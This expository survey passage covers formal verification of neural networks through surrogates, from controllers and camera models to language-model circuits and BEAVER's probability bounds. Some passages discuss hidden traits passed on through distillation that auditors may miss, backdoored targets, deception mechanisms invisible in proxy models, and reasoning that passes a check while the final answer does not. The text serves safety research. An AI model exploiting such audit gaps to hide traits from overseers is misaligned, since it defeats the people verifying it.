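In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) suggest that an instruction to love owls has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal activations. This vector also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student from the same base model can reproduce those changes by learning a similar vector, and so comes to love owls too. Another model represents owls differently, so the same number sequences don't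 give it the same trait. When the researchers added such vectors from an OLMo model back into that model, it became worse at predicting the sequences of a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

Models that share a base usually have the same architecture and size, so a surrogate small enough to verify normally has a different base from its target. Subliminal learning mostly fails between models with different bases. If such a surrogate lacks a hidden trait, that is therefore weak evidence that the target lacks it too.

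Even with a shared base, the effect depends on the training method and the prompt. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it appears when training adjusts a small add-on to the weights and disappears when training adjusts all the weights. One student, trained on numbers from a teacher with a strong preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals when tested with the system prompt used in training. With an empty system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, close to the 8.9% measured before training. An auditor who used the empty prompt could easily have missed the trait.

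The trait that appears in the student may also differ from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to their teacher's. An auditor who finds an odd preference in a student should therefore test the teacher for related preferences as well.

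## Controllers and errors that accumulate

A controller reads the state of a physical system, such as a car's position and speed, and chooses an action, which changes the state it reads next. If a surrogate classifier scores one image slightly differently from its target, the next image is unaffected. But if a surrogate steers a car slightly differently, the car ends up somewhere else, and from then on the two models receive different inputs. ε-equivalence compares the models only on the same input, so it doesn't limit how far the surrogate's car can get from the target's, as Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024) point out in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*.

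### How a small error grows

Suppose the surrogate and the target start from the same state, and each step multiplies the existing deviation between them by at most L and adds at most ε. The deviation is at most ε after one step, Lε + ε after two, and L²ε + Lε + ε after three. After T steps it is at most

ε(1 + L + … + Lᵀ⁻¹) = ε(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1),

or Tε if L = 1. The table shows this bound for ε = 0.01.

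| L | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11.6 | 1,378 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | just under 0.1 | just under 0.1 |

If L is below 1, the bound never exceeds ε/(1 − L), which is 0.1 here. Proving that the surrogate always stays at least 0.1 away from every obstacle therefore also proves that the target never hits one, however long it runs. With L = 1.1, the surrogate would have to stay 11.6 away to cover just 50 steps. Reducing ε to about 0.000086 would instead keep the deviation below 0.1 over those 50 steps, but proving such close agreement may be impossible. The surrogate needs a margin of 2ε for a single decision, but in a loop the margin has to cover all the deviation that accumulates.

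The factor L can come from the surrogate alone. Suppose that from the same state, the two systems' next states differ by at most ε, and that one step of the surrogate system always brings two different states closer together by a factor L. If the target is in state a and the surrogate in state b, the distance between their next states is at most

ε + L · |a − b|.

The first term compares the two systems at a, and the second compares the surrogate with itself at a and b. Engineers therefore need to prove this second property, called *contraction*, only for the small model. Contraction is stricter than ordinary stability, which allows a deviation to grow for a while before it dies away. The ε link still has to hold wherever the target goes, but the bound keeps the target near the surrogate's path, so the link only has to cover states near that path.

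### Comparing two controllers

Habeeb and colleagues study a controller that engineers have verified and then retrain on new data. To reuse the old proof, they need constants c and ε such that whenever the inputs to the old and new controllers differ by at most δ, the outputs differ by at most cδ + ε. An ε-equivalent pair satisfies this if either controller has a slope of at most c.

They consider systems whose next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the state, u is the controller's output, and A and B are fixed matrices. If ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ are the largest factors by which these matrices can stretch their inputs, each step multiplies the deviation by at most

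L = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖c

and adds at most ‖B‖ε. If the old controller stays further from danger than the resulting bound for some number of steps, the new one is safe for that number of steps too.

To prove the link, the method merges the two controllers into one network that takes a separate input for each. The merged network computes the distance between the two inputs and the distance between the two outputs, and an ordinary verifier searches for a pair of inputs that breaks the limit. Each check took less than a second for eight pairs of small networks from an aircraft collision benchmark. For larger rocket-landing controllers with 900 to 1,600 hidden neurons, the verifier usually found violations within seconds, but proofs took longer.

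The rocket experiments show how loose the resulting bound can be. With c = 1 and ε = 2, L is 1.101, and the bound on the combined deviation in height and speed is 3.2 after 10 steps. After 100 steps it is about 30,000, although the rocket starts at a height of 60 and would fall only 4 units in that time at its initial speed. Habeeb and colleagues also tried modified equations that shrink the height and speed by a fifth at every step. This reduces L to 0.901, and the bound never exceeds about 2. In both cases the actual deviations were smaller than the bound, but the gap was much larger when L was above 1.

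One reason for the gap is that the formula doesn't account for controllers correcting errors. Suppose the next state is x + u and the surrogate chooses u = −0.1x, which pushes the state back toward 0. The target's output is always within 0.01 of the surrogate's. The formula adds the size of the controller's effect to that of the physics, giving L = 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the bound on the deviation between their states after 50 steps is 11.6. But the surrogate's correction shrinks any deviation, so the true factor is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the deviation stays below 0.1. Both bounds are valid for the same pair of controllers, but the second is over 100 times tighter because it treats the controller and the physics as one system.

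For the original rocket equations, ‖A‖ alone is 1.001, so the formula can't give a factor below 1 for any controller. Habeeb and colleagues list tighter bounds and nonlinear systems as future work.

### Replacing the equations of motion

A surrogate can also replace the model of the physical system. The quadrotor benchmark in the 2026 verification competition used such a surrogate without testing its approximation error. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe prove an upper bound on their surrogate's error and build that bound into the surrogate.

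They start from equations that give the rate of change of the state as f(x), and train a small ReLU network N to approximate f. They then prove that N(x) is within ε of f(x) for every state x in a chosen region. The abstraction is a system whose state changes at the rate

N(x) + d,

where d is a disturbance that can take any value of size up to ε at any moment. While the original system stays in the region, its rate of change is always within ε of N(x), so some permitted disturbance reproduces it exactly. Every path of the original system is therefore also a path of the abstraction. This makes the abstraction an over-approximation, so a proof that it is safe carries over to the original. If the original equations already include a disturbance of size up to δ, the network has to be within ε − δ of f.

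The method builds the network in a loop. A learner fits the network to sample points, and a solver then searches the whole region for a state where the error exceeds the limit. If the solver finds one, the learner adds that state and others near it to the samples and retrains the network. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the abstraction is ready. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so tools for piecewise linear systems can then verify it.

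The error still accumulates, but now the verifier accounts for it. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the system starts at 0. If N(x) = −x, the network's dynamics pull the state back toward 0, and no disturbance can push it beyond 0.1. If N(x) = x, they push it away from 0, and by time 5 the state may be anywhere between about −14.7 and 14.7. The proof then fails if that range includes an unsafe state. An unstable system can make the abstraction too loose to be useful, but it can't lead to a false proof.

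Abate and colleagues report results comparable to those of Flow*, an established tool for such systems. Their method also handled equations that violate Lipschitz continuity, a smoothness condition on which Flow* relies. But these systems are small; the largest model in the annual competition they drew on had seven variables. The solver also requires f as a formula, and the proof applies to a real vehicle only as far as that formula describes the vehicle.

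### Replacing the camera

Many controllers take camera images as input, and no formula gives the image for each state. An engineer might want to prove that a network recognizes every image of a car 5 meters ahead, but nobody can define that set of images mathematically, because it depends on the weather, the car's appearance and everything else on the road.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) replaces the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to produce realistic images. Its generator takes the state and a few extra numbers, called latents, that vary the details of the image. The generator and the controller together form one network that takes a state and returns an action, so a verifier can analyze the whole loop. The proof covers every image the generator can produce within the chosen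 range of latents, but, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

Their main experiment is an emergency braking system that has to stop a car before it reaches a stationary one. They divided all combinations of distances up to 60 meters and speeds up to 30 meters per second into 10,000 cells. Simulations found collisions in 3,463 of them. Analyzing one control step at a time, the verifier couldn't prove any of the other cells safe, even those where the braking car is far away and barely moving.

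This failure comes from errors that accumulate in the verifier itself. A car in the slowest cells moves at most 1.5 centimeters per step, while a cell is 60 centimeters wide. If the car starts near the edge of its cell, it may cross into the next one, and the method then counts every position in that cell as possible, including the far edge. After about 100 such steps, the method can't rule out a collision. If it analyzes two or three steps at once, it rounds up to whole cells less often. With three steps, the verifier proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided.

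Reducing control decisions from 20 to 5 per second made the system easier to verify but slightly more dangerous. The undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the car moves further in each step, while the number of unsafe cells rose by 4.4%.

Two years later, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett settled every cell of this benchmark in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). Much of the improvement came from also working backward from the collision to find which states can lead to it. They also verified most of a color version, for which they built a new generator.

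| Images | Surrogate for the camera | Method | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grayscale | GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Color | New generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The grayscale benchmark is now completely solved, but its generator imitates the camera poorly. Akinwande and colleagues compared its images with camera images held out from training, using a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The generator, a GAN, scored 0.449. It reproduced the average brightness of the scene but lost much of its structure. The new color generator scored 0.823 with 29,000 parameters, compared with 0.489 for a color GAN with 3.86 million. At least in this case, the surrogate that was easier to verify was also more faithful.

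The new generator also makes it clearer what a proof covers, because its latents are physical quantities with stated ranges. The grayscale GAN's latents can each vary between −0.01 and 0.01, but they have no physical meaning, so nobody can say what weather or lighting that range includes.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the latents. Their generator produces one image per state, which tightens the verifier's bounds but leaves out variation in lighting and weather. They train it to produce images on which the controller acts as it would on the camera's images, giving more weight to the pixels that affect the controller most. Actions are the right thing to match, since a difference in the background does no harm if the car still brakes the same way. But as with distillation, training doesn't bound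 the largest difference in actions.

To transfer a proof to the real camera, engineers would have to show that the controller's action on every real image is close to its action on some generated image of the same state. They can only estimate this from samples, and rare exceptions matter more in a loop because each run has many steps. The braking runs last up to 238 steps, so if the controller's actions on real images fall outside the allowed error at one step in 10,000 on average, up to 2.4% of runs may contain such a step. Akinwande and colleagues also state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera, and the camera images they use come from a driving simulator.

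### Deploying the student

If engineers deploy the verified student instead of the teacher, they do not need to transfer the proof to the teacher. The student then only has to perform well enough on average, and occasional disagreements with the teacher do not invalidate the proof.

In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019) present R4V, a tool for this. An engineer specifies which layers to remove or shrink, and the tool builds the smaller network and distills the original into it. They tested it on DAVE-2, a network that steers a car from camera images, using ten properties. Each property requires the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of the recorded angle when the pixels of a given image change slightly. On the original network, the verifier ran for more than five hours per property without proving or disproving any of them. The table shows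 some of the smaller networks.

| Network | Neurons | Mean squared difference from original | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82,669 | 0 | 0 |
| Two fully connected layers removed | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 |
| Two convolutional layers removed | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 |
| Four convolutional layers removed | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 |
| All but one computing layer removed | 11 | 0.062 | 10 |

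Removing less than 2% of the neurons made all ten properties provable, while removing more neurons from other layers was less effective. Three of the 16 student models met the researchers' limits of three hours per property and a mean squared difference of 0.01.

The 11-neuron student shows why proofs alone don't justify deploying a network. A network that always steers straight ahead is perfectly robust, and it would satisfy any of these properties whose recorded angle is within 10 degrees of straight. Verification can also show that a student isn't fit for use. R4V produced a student of a drone controller with 475,000 neurons. A verifier could settle all 20 properties on that student, and 12 of them were false.

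A student can also be easier to verify without being smaller. In *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, Fan, Huang and colleagues keep the teacher's architecture and train the student to have a lower *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast its output can change with its input. This helps the verifier because uncertainty about the car's position then causes less uncertainty about its next action.

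Training has to balance reducing the constant against matching the teacher. At each step, the method calculates which change to the weights would reduce the constant and which would reduce the difference from the teacher. If the two changes are compatible, it adjusts the weights in a direction between them. If they conflict, it improves one goal while trying not to worsen the other, usually giving priority to matching the teacher until the difference is small enough.

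In their test, a controller with two layers of 20 neurons had to steer a simulated car around an obstacle and reach a target area after 40 steps. The verifier ReachNN gave these results:

| Controller | Lipschitz constant | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 244.3 | Bounds too loose at step 15 | 13 hours |
| First student | 100.0 | Bounds too loose at step 34 | 3.8 hours |
| Second student | 13.1 | Proved safe for all 40 steps | 1.3 hours |

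The second student turned more slowly than the teacher and passed closer to the obstacle. Its path was therefore less cautious, although it was the only one of the three controllers with a proof. All three appeared safe in simulations. A second verifier, Verisig, failed on all three controllers in a similar set, including one with a constant of only 17.1.

The student can be a decision tree instead of a neural network. VIPER, a method by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), extracts such a tree from a trained controller. A simple tree might brake if the obstacle is less than 20 meters away and the speed is above 5 meters per second, and coast otherwise. The action is constant within each branch, so the verifier only has to analyze the physics. Fan and colleagues agree that trees are easier to verify, but note that trees suit only controllers that choose from a fixed list of actions. A tree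 with one constant action per branch would need at least 100 branches, and usually far more, to imitate to within 0.01 a steering command that varies continuously between −1 and 1.

The 2026 braking results show a similar tradeoff for larger networks. To verify the color version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the network that estimates distance from the image with a convolutional one, because the original's attention layers are hard to analyze. In 10 GPU-hours, they proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network but only 10 with the original. However, the convolutional network's distance estimates were off by 38 centimeters on average, compared with 17 for the original. For the proof to apply to their car, engineers would have to deploy the less accurate network, and the proof would still depend on how well the generator imitates the camera.

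## Language models

Verifiers could work through every distance and speed of the emergency braking system, but language models have far too many possible inputs for this. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 *tokens* (words and pieces of words), which allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. Researchers have therefore worked on narrower problems, such as verifying one small task inside a language model, replacing a network with ordinary code, or verifying the answers to a single prompt.

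### Verifying one circuit

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Neel Somani verifies circuits that choose between two tokens. One task is to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark, whichever matches the opening one. The other is to do the same with square and curly brackets. The proofs compare only the scores of the two candidates and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. They cover four properties:

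- The circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program on every prompt in the domain.
- Irrelevant changes to the prompt don't alter the choice.
- Every connection in the circuit matters, because removing it changes the choice on at least one prompt.
- The choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's final internal state changes by up to a fixed amount.

The simplest method is to give the circuit itself to a solver. For a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and 128 possible inputs per task, the solver proved all four properties for both tasks. But when Somani retrained the model with the same architecture, the robustness proof failed on 64 of the 128 inputs for each task, although no violation turned up. It failed because one step rescales the model's internal values by different rules in different ranges, and the proof method can't reason across the boundary between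 two ranges. The proof succeeded for a version without this step. In a model the size of GPT-2, direct encoding becomes intractable because attention multiplies so many pairs of input-dependent numbers.

Another approach is to check a surrogate instead of the circuit itself. As described earlier, a small ReLU network reproduces the circuit's choices, and a solver compares a short program with that network. Somani tried this on two circuits from earlier work on transformers with few nonzero weights.

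| Task | Program's agreement on the examples used to build it | Program compared with the surrogate on the whole bounded domain |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 100% | Solver found a counterexample |
| Brackets | 100% | Solver proved them equivalent |

The counterexample has three tokens: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program output a double quotation mark, while the circuit and the surrogate both output a single quotation mark. The program's answer looks correct, so an auditor could easily have accepted the program as a description of the circuit, even though the circuit's actual behavior differed slightly from the intended behavior the program described. For brackets, the proof extends to the circuit only if the surrogate matches the circuit on the whole domain.

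The third route is to change the language model until it contains a circuit that a verifier can handle. Somani trained a model of GPT-2's size with piecewise linear activations and a simpler form of attention, then removed all 25 normalization layers with almost no loss of accuracy. A small exact circuit was still hard to find. A quotation circuit with 17 connections, selected on 768 prompts, made the right choice on 511 of 512 new ones. A bracket circuit got all 512 right, but only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads.

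Somani therefore replaced two attention heads with short programs that use each token's identity and position to decide which tokens to read. Retraining the whole model made its choices correct again, but it no longer needed the programs, since removing both changed none of its choices. The original model already had a backup for the two heads, since it still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts with them removed. To keep the model from learning another way around the programs, Somani trained only the parameters attached to them.

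The resulting circuit has three connections: from the token embeddings to the model's first feed-forward layer, from that layer to one of the installed programs, and from the program to the output scores. The verifier proved all four properties for the 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. The circuit's choice stays the same when the numbers in its final internal state change by up to 0.01. For the most sensitive prompt, the limit is about 0.015.

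As Somani acknowledges, a computer can compare the choices on 1,280 prompts by running the circuit on each, so a solver adds little to that part. The robustness result covers infinitely many changes to numbers inside the circuit, but no changes to the wording of a prompt. These results don't establish anything about prompts outside the list, and Somani reports an input outside it on which the circuit fails. The full model also keeps the backup route, so it may close quotations without using the verified circuit.

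The proof applies to the modified model, and Somani doesn't claim that the original contains this circuit. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the modified version, as with the verified students in the previous section. The modification makes the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 24.67 to 25.57.

### Replacing the network with code

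In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose replacing entire networks with verified code. They argue that neural networks are powerful because a small change to the weights causes a small change in the error, so training can improve a network step by step. A search through computer programs has no such guidance. But once training has found a good algorithm, they see no need to keep running it as a network. An AI system would extract the algorithm, write it as ordinary software and prove that the software meets its specification. Engineers would then deploy only the software.

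As with a verified student, the proof does not have to apply to the original network, but the software has to be good enough to replace it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, which assumes that a program can express what the network has learned in a form that a verifier can handle. They describe the inner workings of language models as far too messy for easy verification. If much of a model's ability consists of millions of small statistical regularities, a program that reproduces them may be just as messy.

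They describe two ways to get the code. A model could write down its own knowledge as a program, or another AI system could extract the program from the model's weights. They worry that a model may need human-level general intelligence to describe itself this way. In that case, the method would become available only after people had built the kind of system it was meant to make safe.

They also argue that only proof can guarantee safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful adversary may find. However, the theorem doesn't limit the proof's length. A safe system's shortest safety proof can be too long for anyone to find or store, so failing to find a proof doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

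*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of proposals with three components. A *world model* predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The world model is a surrogate for the world, and Dalrymple and colleagues want it to over-approximate the possible effects where feasible. For the AI system, they suggest verifying simplified abstractions of its neural networks or replacing the networks with code extracted from them. Alternatively, the verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it, which requires no surrogate for the AI system but still depends on the world model.

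### Objections and replies

Doubts about provable safety are older than both proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics may become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. He also suspects that any general AI people could prove safe in advance would need too much computing power to build.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the point about physics by arguing that current theories appear to be completely accurate under the conditions in which AI systems operate, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They acknowledge the computing required and describe the complexity of building and verifying physics-based world models as immense. They hope to reduce it by combining approximate models, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as a collection of molecules.

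They also discuss the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. One of their replies is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This keeps the guarantee honest but can make it very weak. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, it is only about 37%.

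Another reply is that an AI system can reliably carry out a complicated, dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough to model. But this shows only that the AI system could have an accurate model, not that people could have one they can inspect and a verifier can use. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be a tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability, especially for human behavior. They propose a world model that allows a set of possible human behaviors, and they require safety for all of them. This is another over-approximation, and it may be too loose to prove anything useful.

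Proponents of world models reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. Nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice from a chatbot, but they argue that most other approaches also need some formal statement of what the system should do. That is a fair answer to critics who prefer another approach, but it doesn't make the definition easier to write. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with tasks that are easier to specify, such as preventing anyone from logging in to a computer without valid credentials.

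### Programs extracted from small networks

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues, 2024) describes a first attempt to extract programs from neural networks automatically. The tool, MIPS, works on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state. It trains the smallest network it can find that performs a task perfectly on test data, then simplifies the weights without changing what the network computes. Next, it looks for clusters in the internal states and labels them with bits or integers. Finally, it searches for short formulas that describe how the labels change, and writes them out as a Python program.

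In a network that adds binary numbers, the internal states form four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. MIPS found that the output bit is 1 when an odd number of the two input bits and the old carry are 1, and that the new carry is 1 when at least two of them are. This is ordinary column addition in binary. Michaud and colleagues used the verification language Dafny to prove that the resulting program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including numbers outside the test set.

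MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, all of which the networks had learned perfectly. It failed when the clusters were too noisy or when a network stored information as continuous values, and the failed tasks included tracking the largest number seen so far. The proof about addition covers the extracted program, while the evidence that the network does the same comes from tests. Michaud and colleagues leave transformers and much larger networks to future work.

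### Shorter proofs from understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) verify the original network and use an explanation of how it works to shorten the proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and a single attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower one, then copies whatever it attends to.

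A proof based on this explanation keeps the parts of the model that the explanation covers and assumes the worst case for the rest. The table shows the accuracy that three proofs guarantee, averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyze the model's three main paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
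| Also use the explanation of how each path works | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof is a good trade-off, since it takes about four million times fewer operations and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. But the shortest proof in the table guarantees a much lower accuracy, although the models are almost always right. Some proofs of similar length that used less of the explanation guaranteed only about 0.0003%.

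The main obstacle to extending this approach to larger models is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Suppose an explanation leaves an error of up to 0.01 in each of 100 components. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. But unless someone has shown why they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. Later layers can magnify the error further, just as an unstable system magnified the controllers' errors in the previous section. Even a good explanation of every component may therefore give a useless guarantee for the whole model.

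### Bounding a language model's own answers

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) verifies full-sized language models without a surrogate. Given one prompt and a rule for acceptable answers, it computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the model's answer follows the rule. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. BEAVER explores the possible answers as a tree, always extending the most probable unfinished one.

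Suppose a prompt asks for someone's email address, and the rule forbids giving it. The model begins with "Sorry" with probability 0.6, with the address with probability 0.3 and with something else with probability 0.1. After "Sorry" it stops with probability 0.9, and after the address with probability 0.8. Three runs of the model provide all these numbers:

- The complete answer "Sorry" has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and follows the rule.
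- The complete answer with only the address has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and breaks it.
- The remaining 0.22 belongs to unfinished answers.

The probability of an acceptable answer is therefore between 0.54 and 0.54 + 0.22 = 0.76. Exploring more answers can only narrow this range, so the bounds are valid whenever the user stops.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using rules against leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language, with 300 prompts for each rule. They called a prompt "risky" if the model's probability of following the rule was below 90%, and "safe" otherwise. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that samples complete answers, with 4.4 times fewer runs of the model. Verifying one prompt took about two minutes for toxicity or insecure code.

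The tool works with any fixed rule that a program can check from the answer. The proof is only as reliable as that rule, which for toxicity is the output of another neural network. The proof also covers only the given prompt, so it doesn't apply if a user changes a word. To make broader claims, Wadhwa and colleagues sample prompts from a collection of requests combined with manipulative instructions. They conclude with 95% confidence that for each model, at least 42% of the prompts in the email collection are risky.

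These bounds are better suited to finding problems than to ruling them out. A prompt labeled "safe" may still produce a forbidden answer up to one time in ten. Stricter thresholds would require exploring more of the possible answers, and in the toxicity tests about 22% of the probability remained unexplored on average for two of the models. Answers were limited to 16 or 32 tokens because the number of possible answers grows rapidly with length. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities. Model size matters much less than in ordinary verification, since a larger model only makes each run slower.

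Wadhwa and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some models write before answering, which people often use as a stand-in for the answer itself. They sampled reasoning in which the model drafted code that passed the security rule, then bounded the probability that the final answer would pass too. For 22% of these drafts from one model and 49% from another, the final answer was risky, which checking only the reasoning would have missed.

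### Abilities the surrogate lacks

A surrogate small enough to verify may be unable to do what an auditor is worried about. The objection runs like this:

1. The target has some ability that the surrogate lacks.
2. A certain harmful behavior requires that ability.
3. So the surrogate can't show the behavior on any input.
4. A proof that the surrogate never shows it would therefore succeed whether or not the target does.

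So the proof is no evidence that the target is safe.

The claim about abilities is hard to dispute for current language models. In most cases, verifiers can handle only networks with at most a few million parameters, and a network that small can't write working software to break into a computer.

Some behaviors, such as carrying out a successful attack on a computer, require skill that a small model lacks, but others, such as insulting a user, don't. The wording of the property also matters. A small model can't write a working attack, but it may produce text that looks like an attempt at one, so the surrogate could still violate a rule against attempts.

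The last step assumes that nobody has proved a link between the two models. If the surrogate's outputs exactly match the target's on some domain, the surrogate must also produce any harmful output the target produces there. So either the target doesn't show the behavior on that domain, or the surrogate has the ability after all. For distilled students, the objection is therefore a reason to expect no close link on the inputs that matter most.

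This objection does not apply to over-approximations, because they include every answer the target might give. For the same reason, they avoid false proofs about backdoored targets. It is difficult, however, to build an over-approximation that includes all of those answers and still excludes harmful ones.

The *BEAVER* experiments include two sizes of Qwen3, which allows a limited test of the smaller model as a surrogate for the larger. The table shows, for each size, how many of the 300 prompts BEAVER proved risky or safe.

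| Rule against | Model | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Toxic language | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Insecure code | Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Insecure code | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 |

The smaller model looks clearly safer on toxicity, so using it as a surrogate would probably overstate the larger model's safety. The undecided prompts leave some doubt, since they could in principle cancel the difference. The two models are almost the same on insecure code.

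These results don't confirm the capability objection, because even a weak model can write toxic text or insecure code. The size comparison is also imperfect, because the larger model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Factors other than size also matter, since an older Qwen model with 14 billion parameters was risky on 262 of the toxicity prompts and safe on none. A better test would use several ordinary models from one family and a harmful behavior that only the larger ones can carry out.

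### Looking for mechanisms in a proxy

Some researchers use a surrogate to study how a language model works inside rather than to prove properties of its outputs. A common choice is the *sparse autoencoder*, a network that reconstructs the model's internal values from a small number of active features, which people can try to interpret. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call such networks proxy models and warn against treating them as the model itself. The language model may contain a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the proxy, and the proxy may contain mechanisms that the language model lacks.

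The simplified transformers described earlier didn't match their originals on unfamiliar inputs, but even a proxy that matched its original on every input could compute its outputs differently. For example, a model might sum three numbers by adding the first two and then the third, while its proxy adds the last two and then the first.

Barez and colleagues suggest *interchange interventions*, which copy an internal value from one run into another. The model and its proxy both return 6 for the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Their outputs differ when each network's intermediate sum from a second run, on 4, 5 and 7, replaces the one in the first run. The model's intermediate sum is 4 + 5 = 9, so it returns 9 + 3 = 12. The proxy's is 5 + 7 = 12, so it returns 1 + 12 = 13. The mismatch shows that the two intermediate sums don't play the same role.

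Researchers can try only a sample of such swaps on a large model, so a proxy that passes may still differ from the model on swaps they haven't tried. Barez and colleagues also propose, as a direction for future research, looking for a theorem that limits how far the internal computations of the proxy and the model can differ when the proxy reconstructs the model's values to a given accuracy. This would be an ε bound on mechanisms instead of outputs.
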